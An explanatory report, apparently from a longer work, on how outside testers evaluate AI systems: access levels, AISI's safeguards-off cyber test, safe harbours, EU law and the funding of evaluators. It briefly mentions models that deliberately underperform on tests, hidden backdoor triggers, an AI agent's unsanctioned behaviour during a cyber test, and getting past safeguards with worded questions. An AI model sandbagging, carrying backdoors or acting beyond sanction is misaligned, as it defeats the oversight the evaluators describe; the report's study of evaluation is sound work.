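### Which findings outlast the models?

A test's cases stay useful for longer than any one model's score. OpenAI could change ChatGPT Health tomorrow, and the 52 per cent figure would describe an old version. Researchers could still put the 60 cases to each new version, along with some unpublished ones.

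Findings about people should last longer, because a new model doesn't change how a worried person describes a headache. A chatbot could get the missing details by questioning the user as a doctor would, and developers may already have made chatbots better at this. Repeating the Oxford study might then give a different result, but the original conversations would still show which failures to look for.

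In the trial, exam scores did not predict people's results with models from three developers, which suggests that the finding was not specific to one product. Ten cases is a small number, though, and a future exam might predict better. The faults that Bean, Kearns and colleagues found in benchmarks do not depend on the model, so a badly chosen set of questions will remain a problem until someone replaces it.

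Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved slowly across 15 models, which is stronger evidence than a result from one model. The trend could still end, and detecting that would take more measurements, work that does little to advance an academic career.

Claims that AI cannot do something need the most caution. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent found more realistic data than the first agent had, but it spent its $3,000 in about two days, and its paper had most of the same faults. The failure was not unique to Claude, but the repeat covered only one question, and both models date from 2026. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. On CORE-Bench Hard, a newer model and better software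 raised the top score from about half of the tasks to more than three-quarters, even before people corrected the marking.

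## How much access do outside testers get compared with developers and governments?

A developer's own testers can examine every version of a model, including versions the company never releases. Government and contracted evaluators can test some models before release if the developer agrees. Broadcasters, libraries, universities and consumer groups usually have the same access as any customer, and only once a product is on sale. They can check everyday answers, but they can seldom find out why an answer was wrong or what the model could do with its safeguards off.

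### What each level of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators, AL1, AL2 and AL3. They designed them for tests of dangerous capabilities under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for developers. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the tester can find |
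|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers from the model before release, including versions with safeguards off; its written reasoning; its standing instructions; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus the probabilities of possible next words, the ability to retrain the model on the tester's examples, and details of the developer's own test methods | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out; more precise error rates |
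| AL3 | All of AL2, plus a full view of the model's internals, a breakdown of its training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test; mistakes in the developer's own testing |

An ordinary customer has less access than AL1 provides.

The probabilities in AL2 can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one "yes", while one who also sees the probabilities might get the 1-in-10,000 figure from a single reply. This works less well for long answers, which a model can word in many ways.

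A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still be able to, and retraining it on a few examples can reveal this. With AL3, a tester can also look inside the model for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. A tester who can only ask the model questions would have to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried this depth of access on any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its internals private.

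Information about an AI system is often more useful to public interest evaluators than access to its internals. For example, the librarians whose AI search tool refused to search for "Tulsa race massacre" only needed details of its content filter. Clarivate could have saved them months of guessing with a few paragraphs. Charnock and colleagues include such details among the information that a developer could give evaluators.

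The length of access also matters. Under the Code of Practice, 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, but AISI, like Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run tests they already have but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model and then release a version that differs from the one tested.

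### What state and contracted evaluators get

AISI, the British government's AI evaluator, started in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safeguards to attack. The companies also told both agencies how the safeguards worked and where they had known weaknesses. With this information, a tester can start with the likely faults instead of having to search for them as an outsider does.

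Much of this access depends on the developer's consent. The American centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Access for contracted evaluators varies more. Some can only ask an unreleased model questions, while others can study a company's systems from the inside. For example, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff.

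Even favoured outside testers know less than the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that, after one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance has some value, but an evaluator who could read those results would not have to rely on the company's word.

### A test that needed OpenAI's help

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI had built a series of increasingly difficult networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, another model had been the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. Zero Energy had stronger defences. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says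 its builders had analysed the likely threats, reviewed the security design and had not deliberately planted a way in.

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent, but an attacker needs only one success.

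Thesis9 also points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out. Such models also have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the firm's easy challenges on real software and hardware, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category. Still, the British result was serious enough for the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

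A test like this needs only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, since a tester can see whether the model gets into the network without looking inside it. The access was nonetheless deep, because OpenAI had to allow a version with the safeguards off, which no subscription provides.

No broadcaster or library could have run the test. Computing was the cheapest part, at $50 for the quickest run. The tester also needs a realistic network, people who can work out how the model got in, and a way to keep the model from attacking anything outside the simulation. Containing the model is hard even for specialists. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine cyber tests. In October 2026 it described how it had tightened security around its evaluations and what it still had to do. A library that accidentally let a hacking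 agent onto its network would endanger its readers' records and would struggle to justify having run the test.

AISI acknowledges that the test's results do not show how the models behave with their safeguards on, as in the version the public uses. A tester with an ordinary account can examine that version but faces other limits.

### Limits on testers with ordinary accounts

Public interest evaluators cannot test unreleased models, so they find faults only after people have begun to rely on the product. This delay is tolerable for a wrong answer about a refund, which the developer can correct later, but finding the fault after release is too late if the model helps someone make a weapon.

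Contracts limit testers as well. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 barred customers from extracting answers automatically, getting round limits on use or bypassing safety measures. A journalist who types 30 questions about the news into ChatGPT breaks none of these rules. A consumer group that uses a program to put 3,000 questions to the chat page might break the rule on automatic extraction, and a tester who tries to defeat the safeguards might break the rule on safety measures.

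A developer that objects to a test can close the tester's account without going to court. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Reid Southen, a film artist, wrote in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney had produced close copies of film scenes. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. A ban would be a nuisance for a large broadcaster, where any employee could open another account, but it could do more harm to a student whose thesis depends on access to one product.

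Unannounced updates can make test results misleading. Suppose a consumer group tests an assistant over two weeks and the developer changes the model after the first. If the assistant gets 30 per cent of answers wrong in the first week and 20 per cent in the second, the group will publish an error rate of 25 per cent, which describes neither version. Some developers let API customers choose a dated version of a model that stays the same until the company retires it. That makes a test easier to repeat, but the tester is then not using the same app as the public.

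### Safe harbour

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 22 colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* argued that developers' rules against misuse also deter honest researchers, who fear these penalties.

Longpre and his colleagues proposed legal and technical protections for researchers. The legal protection is a promise by developers not to sue over research that follows accepted rules for avoiding harm and reporting flaws. The technical protection covers researchers' accounts, since they can't continue testing if they're locked out. A company's automatic systems may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, so they suggested that universities or non-profit bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Suspended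 researchers would also have a fair way to appeal, with independent review.

Criminals might call themselves researchers, but the proposal reduces this risk by keeping the rules against harmful acts in force and letting someone other than the applicant judge good faith. It does not give anyone deeper access to the product, but researchers would have less to fear when they test it.

A year later Longpre was among 34 experts who called for better treatment of outside researchers. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, introduce their work, which includes legal wording that developers can copy. They warn that many researchers who find a flaw do not report it, or tell only one of the companies it affects. (Systems for reporting flaws are a subject of their own.)

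In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, published a safe harbour for AI research. Participating companies promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else does. They can advertise this with a banner on their HackerOne profile. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) names no company that had adopted it.

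The framework builds on the US Department of Justice's 2022 announcement that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Finding a way to steal another user's conversations is plainly security research, but measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from suing.

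OpenAI and Anthropic have kept more control over outside research. OpenAI chooses the members of its outside testing network, commissions their work and decides who does what. Some members may contribute as little as five hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme for work on safety and misuse. Anthropic's policy protects people who look for security flaws, provided they do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists. Anthropic asks them to notify it before publishing, which it says is only to agree on timing.

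These rules suit someone who finds a security flaw in a website, but they fit consumer tests badly. A wrong answer about a flight refund is not a security flaw, and measuring an error rate takes hundreds of questions, which is more than the minimum needed to prove that errors occur. Developers have little reason to sue over such tests, and a lawsuit would draw attention to the results. A safe harbour for public interest evaluators would mainly help people who test safeguards, run large automated tests or work without the support of an institution's lawyers.

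American state legislators have done little to help outside testers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten bills on advanced AI includes a safe harbour for people who use AI models in security research. These researchers mostly use AI to test other software, so the protection they need differs somewhat from what people testing the AI itself need.

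### What EU law provides

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than any of these voluntary schemes. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and signatories promise to give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta declined.

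The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not precisely define the term. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that signatories must provide. They equate AL2 with the current state of the art, argue that developers could already offer it, and treat AL3 as experimental. They concede that others may interpret the Code differently, as a developer's lawyers probably would.

After release, signatories must still let outside evaluators study the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the model's written reasoning, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an existing one. The Code also has a safe harbour that covers both halves of the 2024 proposal. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. A developer may normally delay publication by no more than 30 working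 days.

A university laboratory could apply for this access, but the commitments concern grave dangers, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation on a large scale. A broadcaster that wants to know why Gemini leaves out links could not claim access under the Code.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also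 order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, so university researchers who are independent of AI companies could get access that no developer had offered. But they would be working for the Commission on its questions, and would count as state evaluators for that project. A consumer group cannot start such an evaluation itself, but it can send the Commission its findings.

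The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, offers a third route. Article 40 requires the largest ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give approved researchers the data they need to study serious risks to society. A national regulator approves each request. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The definition of a research organisation comes from EU copyright law and covers a university, "including its libraries", so a university librarian could qualify. Non-profit groups have a better chance under a separate rule, which covers data already publicly accessible on a platform and does not require a university post.

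Google Search and Bing are on the Commission's list of very large search engines, so researchers could in principle ask for data on how often AI summaries appear there for health questions. Which? could not tell this from its 40 searches. A standalone assistant falls under the rule only if it counts as a platform or search engine and the Commission has listed it. The law also provides only data about a service, so researchers could see what users received but could not access the model behind the service to turn off a filter and try again.

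### Security objections to deeper access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate controls, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, after which nobody could recall it. More limited access can also leak secrets. Researchers have used the probabilities that come with AL2 to work out details of how a commercial model was built.

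Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, map these dangers for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, and rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leaks |
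|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Being able to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, and being able to ask it questions is among the least dangerous. Asking questions still rates "high" for getting past safeguards because "high" means that the access is a main route for that kind of attack, and people usually get past safeguards with cleverly worded questions. It rates "medium" for theft because a rival can train its own model on a great many of the answers, which is called distillation.

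The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, but the workshops also included people who want wider access. The report recommends controls such as passwords that expire, secure computing environments from which nobody can copy the model, and records of what each tester does. It does not conclude that developers should refuse access.

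The matrix gives little reason to worry about a broadcaster with an ordinary account, since millions of customers can already ask the same questions. The security objection applies to requests for a model's internals or for versions without safeguards, which broadcasters, libraries and consumer groups have rarely needed.

Some of the recommended controls would be awkward for institutions whose purpose is to inform the public. The controls include screening testers' staff, assessing their security before granting access, requiring them to destroy data afterwards, and making them report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. A university could meet most of these, but if it had to destroy the model's answers, nobody else could check how it had marked them. The contract would have to distinguish between data that could help an attacker and ordinary answers that the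 tester may keep and publish.

Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic about the risks. They point out that a developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators send it instructions from outside, or invite them to its offices. Financial and medical regulators already protect trade secrets in similar ways during inspections. But these measures take staff time on both sides, and the developer is likely to give its time first to the evaluators whose approval it needs.

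### What ordinary access does better

A tester with an ordinary account can work without asking permission. The 22 public broadcasters chose their own questions, dates and marking rules, and published results that embarrassed four companies. A tester who relies on special access is in a weaker position, even if the contract allows free publication, because everyone involved knows the developer may not invite the tester back.

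Testers with ordinary access also test the product people use. AISI ran its cyber test with the safeguards off, so the test could not show whether a customer would get help with an attack. A developer cannot easily prepare a model for a tester who looks like any other customer.

Testers with ordinary access can usually find a fault but not its cause. A developer could fix much of this problem without revealing the model's internals. It could publish the name of the model behind each product and the date of every change, tell testers when a filter has blocked an answer, and promise not to suspend them for asking awkward questions. It could also keep old versions available to researchers, with the same search tools and filters. Charnock and colleagues recommend such stable access so that others can repeat a test.

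## Who pays the testers, and how independent does that leave them?

Every institution that tests AI depends on somebody's money, whether a government's, a subscriber's, a donor's or that of the company it is testing. Calling a tester "independent" therefore tells a reader very little. Six narrower questions are more useful, because documents can usually answer them:

- Who pays, and how much?
- Who chooses the tests? A funder can set the subject, the questions or the pass mark.
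- Who can stop publication?
- What else does the tester sell? It may have a rival product, or content that AI companies might buy.
- Who appoints its head, and who can dismiss that person?
- Who can cut off its access to the system?

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who can stop publication | What else it sells | Who appoints its head | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
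| Broadcasters | Licence payers, taxpayers, donors; the BBC collected about £3.8bn in licence fees in 2024/25 | Editors | Their own managers | Journalism that AI companies may want to license | Usually a board, often with some political appointees | The developer, by closing accounts |
| Libraries | Universities, local and national government | Librarians | Their own managers | Very little | The parent university or authority | The software company |
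| Universities | Governments, students, donors, sometimes developers | Researchers, within the terms of a grant | Normally nobody, unless a contract says so | Teaching, patents, consultancy | A governing board | The developer |
| Consumer groups | Members, donors, sometimes developers; Consumer Reports spends over $30m a year on testing and reviews | Staff | Their own managers | Memberships, sometimes an AI product | Their own board | The developer, by closing accounts |
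| State evaluators | Taxpayers; £60m planned for the UK institute in 2026/27 before a later increase, $10m a year for the US centre | Officials, on subjects that ministers set | The government | Usually nothing | Ministers or officials | The developer, where access is voluntary |
| Contracted evaluators | Donors, developers and other clients | Often the evaluator and developer together | Depends on the contract | Tests, benchmarks, advice | Their own board | The developer |
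| Developers | Customers and investors | The company | The company | The product under test | The company | Nobody outside the company |

The contract for a single project can change any of these usual arrangements, as happened with one of the best-known benchmarks in AI.

### The benchmark OpenAI owned

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced a model, o3, that solved 25.2 per cent of them, when the previous best was 2.0 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI used the result in its marketing. The public had no way of knowing before 20 December that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention the funding, according to *FrontierMath was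 funded by OpenAI*, a forum post that drew attention to it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November and got it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. Even then, Epoch disclosed the funding but not OpenAI's ownership or access.

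More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, and many did not know that an AI company was paying. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling them that much, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so systematically.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and it had agreed verbally not to. But anyone comparing o3 with a rival model needed to know that only OpenAI had the answer key. The trouble was who owned the test and who could keep the sponsor's name out of the paper, so a reader who asked only whether the funder could stop publication of the scores would have been wrongly reassured.

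Epoch's remedy was to keep back the solutions to 50 of the problems. If a model does much worse on those than on the other 250, it may have benefited from seeing solutions. The check is fairly blunt. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the margin of error on the gap between the two scores is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. A model could gain 10 points from leaked solutions without the comparison establishing it. OpenAI also still has the wording of the 50 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

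Epoch AI now discloses much more about its ties to industry. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the organisations Epoch has worked with, and includes a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Epoch promises to disclose industry sponsorship and who has access to the data, and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. It also reports investing part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

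The list gives amounts for large donations but not for Epoch's work for developers, so a reader cannot calculate what share of its income comes from developers. Roughly 96 per cent of the donated money for which Epoch gives a figure came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, which has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. An evaluator with such a donor can afford to lose a developer's contract but would struggle without the donor.

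### Broadcasters with something to sell

Public broadcasters don't sell AI models, but they own journalism that AI companies use. In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity, one of the companies it had been testing. The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action* reports that the BBC told Perplexity to stop copying its content, delete what it had stored and pay compensation. An internal BBC analysis had found significant errors in 17 per cent of Perplexity's answers. Perplexity denied the allegations.

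In its dispute with Perplexity, the BBC asked for money and cited the results of a test it had designed and marked itself. It argued that Perplexity's summaries fell short of BBC editorial guidelines and could damage the BBC's reputation with licence fee payers, according to Data Phoenix's *BBC demands Perplexity stop using its content*.

Disputes like this can end in a commercial deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with one, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). Such a deal would change a publisher's incentives, because bad test results that had strengthened its case would now embarrass a business partner. A broadcaster that publishes a test should therefore disclose its licensing agreements and negotiations as well as its lawsuits.

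The joint study by 22 broadcasters offers some evidence about how much this interest matters. The newsrooms finished collecting the assistants' answers in the same month that the BBC made its threat against Perplexity. Perplexity still did best overall, which would be unlikely if the quarrel had influenced the ranking. Most of the markers worked for other broadcasters, and they did not know which assistant they were marking.

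The influence of an interest that all the broadcasters share is harder to rule out. Links bring readers to their websites, and missing links contributed most to the study's headline figure of 45 per cent. The criterion is reasonable because readers also benefit from links, but a panel of librarians or teachers might have given it less weight.

The finding that AI assistants handle news badly also helps the EBU, which coordinated the study, make a political case. In July 2026 the EBU asked a United Nations meeting on AI to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI governance, Advanced Television reports. This interest does not make the finding wrong, since the assistants did name the wrong Pope and give outdated death tolls.

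### Public money can disappear

A publicly funded broadcaster has less reason to please AI companies, but it has to worry about politicians. Leibniz-HBI's *Challenges and Opportunities* summarises a 2026 comparison of seven European countries by the media researcher Magdalena Stratmann, who found broadcasters' political independence under growing pressure in all of them. How a country decides on the funding matters as much as the amount. Where a government or parliament sets the budget for a short period, it can use the next decision as a threat. Sweden protects its broadcasters better by funding them for several years at a time and keeping the money separate from the state budget.

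American public broadcasters have lost all federal support. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years, and the corporation that distributed the money began to close down. NPR had received only about 1 per cent of its budget directly from the government, but its member stations, which pay for its programmes, relied more on federal money. A year later NPR still tested six chatbots on foreign propaganda, but that test needed only 180 answers. A station that has lost several reporters would find it harder to spare staff for a study in which checking one answer can take hours.

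American libraries have also had their funding threatened. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the main federal source of library grants, cut to the minimum the law allows. A federal judge ruled against dismantling the agency that November, and it then restored the grants it had cancelled. A library with uncertain funding can still try some searches in a catalogue tool, but it is less likely to assign somebody to repeat the test every few months.

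Universities have more sources of income, but some of their testing projects depend on federal grants. In April 2025 the government suspended several dozen grants at Princeton, whose researchers run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A developer's offer of a grant or free computing looks more attractive when public money becomes uncertain. OpenAI, for example, supplied some of the credits for the leaderboard's first round of tests.

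Credits of this kind are useful and cost a developer less than their face value. They also let the developer influence what researchers can afford to study, even if it never asks to see the results. A university team with credits from one developer can test that company's models thousands of times and a rival's only a few hundred. The team can reduce the problem by accepting equal credits from several companies, or by paying the market price for the runs it plans to publish.

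### Consumer groups as competitors and partners

Consumer Reports accepts no free samples for its product ratings, but it runs an AI adviser, AskCR, that competes with the chatbots it tests. Launched in June 2024, AskCR answers shoppers' questions using the organisation's test results and articles. Consumer Reports' *Two Million Questions in AskCR* reports that AskCR took 16 months to reach its first million questions and seven more to reach its second. New users get three free answers, and members get full access.

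Consumer Reports' *Making Conversation* presents AskCR as a non-profit, ad-free alternative to corporate AI products. Consumer Reports has no shareholders to profit from AskCR, but it needs members.

A comparison between AskCR and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is also unfair if the marker treats Consumer Reports' reliability scores as the correct answers. AskCR has those scores, while ChatGPT has to find them on the web or use other evidence, so AskCR should win even if it reasons no better. Consumer Reports could deal with this by asking Which? or a university to write and mark a set of questions, and by publishing AskCR's error rate alongside those of the chatbots. Consumer Reports says it already evaluates AskCR's answers, using language models and human reviewers.

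Common Sense Media, another tester of AI toys, has closer ties to developers. When it announced its AI ratings, OpenAI was among the first companies to take part (Common Sense Media, 2023). Four months later the two became partners and agreed to work on guidelines and teaching materials, and to use Common Sense's ratings to pick out family-friendly GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT (Common Sense Media, 2024).

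In January 2026 the partners merged two competing proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense Media (2026) says it wrote the combined text, which would require independent safety audits of AI products. In May the group launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test products and publish the results. Common Sense Media names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, several investors and a family foundation among the funders.

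The Institute's published terms are better than many. Under them, the Institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations, and it has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Current employees and affiliates of its funders cannot sit on its advisory board, but people who used to work for other technology companies can. One member, John Giannandrea, ran search and AI at Google and later AI at Apple.

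The launch announcement does not say how much each company gives, for how long, or whether it sees results before publication. The amount matters because The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* describes the parent group as a $34 million organisation, which would notice losing a gift of a few million dollars. Common Sense Media's *Partner with us* promises that funding never influences its ratings. Nobody can verify this, but outsiders can check for signs of favouritism. Google was not among the funders named at the launch, so one possible sign would be the Institute regularly rating Gemini lower than ChatGPT and Claude when another tester using the same questions does not.

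In its favour, the group had already published assessments that found risks for teenagers in ChatGPT and Claude. The Institute says it models itself on crash-test ratings, but Euro NCAP, which issues those ratings in Europe, has no carmakers among its members.

### Britain's institute and its ministers

A state evaluator does not need a developer's money, so its independence depends more on the politicians it answers to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of those with published budgets. DSIT (2025), Britain's science department at the time, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends that over the four years to 2029/30, its budget will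 average £90 million a year.

The same package included £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, which tests both companies' models, but a government that accepts credits on this scale has a reason to keep its suppliers happy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argues that safety evaluations must be insulated from industry partnerships.

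Ministers also decide what AISI works on. In February 2025 the science secretary renamed it, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that AISI would no longer work on bias or free speech. Those subjects affect many ordinary users, and other testers now have to cover them.

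In July 2026 a new government abolished the science department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of advanced models. Computer Weekly reports that he asked for reassurance that AISI could keep its momentum.

Parliament has had less influence over AISI than ministers have. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee he chairs had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. AISI then offered a date when members would be away.

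None of this shows that ministers have altered a test result. AISI has continued to publish awkward findings, including its December 2026 report that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network. But a future minister could change AISI's focus, budget or director without having to persuade anyone outside government that its tests were bad.

Personal ties can also cause trouble. Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a British research funding agency with a planned budget of £220 million for 2026/27, and in 2026 he took a senior role at Anthropic. A parliamentary committee chair called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA funds research and does not evaluate models itself, but a university laboratory applying for its money might hesitate to publish a harsh test of Anthropic's Claude.

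### America's secret rules

The American state evaluator is in a weaker position. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

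CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests the company's models.

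The government was also still keeping the text of its voluntary testing framework secret a month after finalising it in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) objects in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or how they reach a decision.

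Londoño accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but he sees no reason to hide definitions and general criteria. Without them, a company that passes may look like a friend of the administration, and one that fails may look like an enemy. He notes that the second suspicion is plausible because the administration has already imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

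Secrecy can also favour large companies, because a large company that has seen the rules can prepare for them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely excluded from the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the government to publish it.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under freedom of information law. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the group received 132 pages in September, but that these revealed very little. The White House later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A broadcaster that withheld documents like this would lose most of its audience's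 trust in its tests, however well it had run them.

### Should anyone believe an interested tester?

Some people would reject any test by an organisation that stands to gain from the result, and they are right to worry about the choices such a tester makes. Before collecting any data, it can pick a subject on which its opponents do badly or set a strict pass mark. Afterwards, it can emphasise the most dramatic number, as the broadcasters did when they announced that AI assistants "misrepresent" the news 45 per cent of the time, a figure that included correct answers without links. A tester can do all this without falsifying anything, and may not notice that it is doing so.

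Applied consistently, though, the rule would leave nobody to test AI. Universities accept credits, consumer groups need members, and state evaluators work for governments that want AI investment. The public would have to rely on developers' own results, and developers have the largest interest. The rule also doesn't account for the direction of a tester's bias. A broadcaster in dispute with Perplexity has a motive to exaggerate Perplexity's errors, so its finding that Perplexity beat three rivals is more believable than the same finding from a Perplexity investor.

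The opposite argument is that a tester's interests hardly matter if it publishes its method and data, since anyone can then check the work. This is often true of marking. If the broadcasters released all their answers, Google could hire outside journalists to mark a random 200. At an hour each, that would take one person about five weeks and give the overall failure rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the new markers found problems in 25 per cent of answers instead of 45, the original marking would probably have been too harsh.

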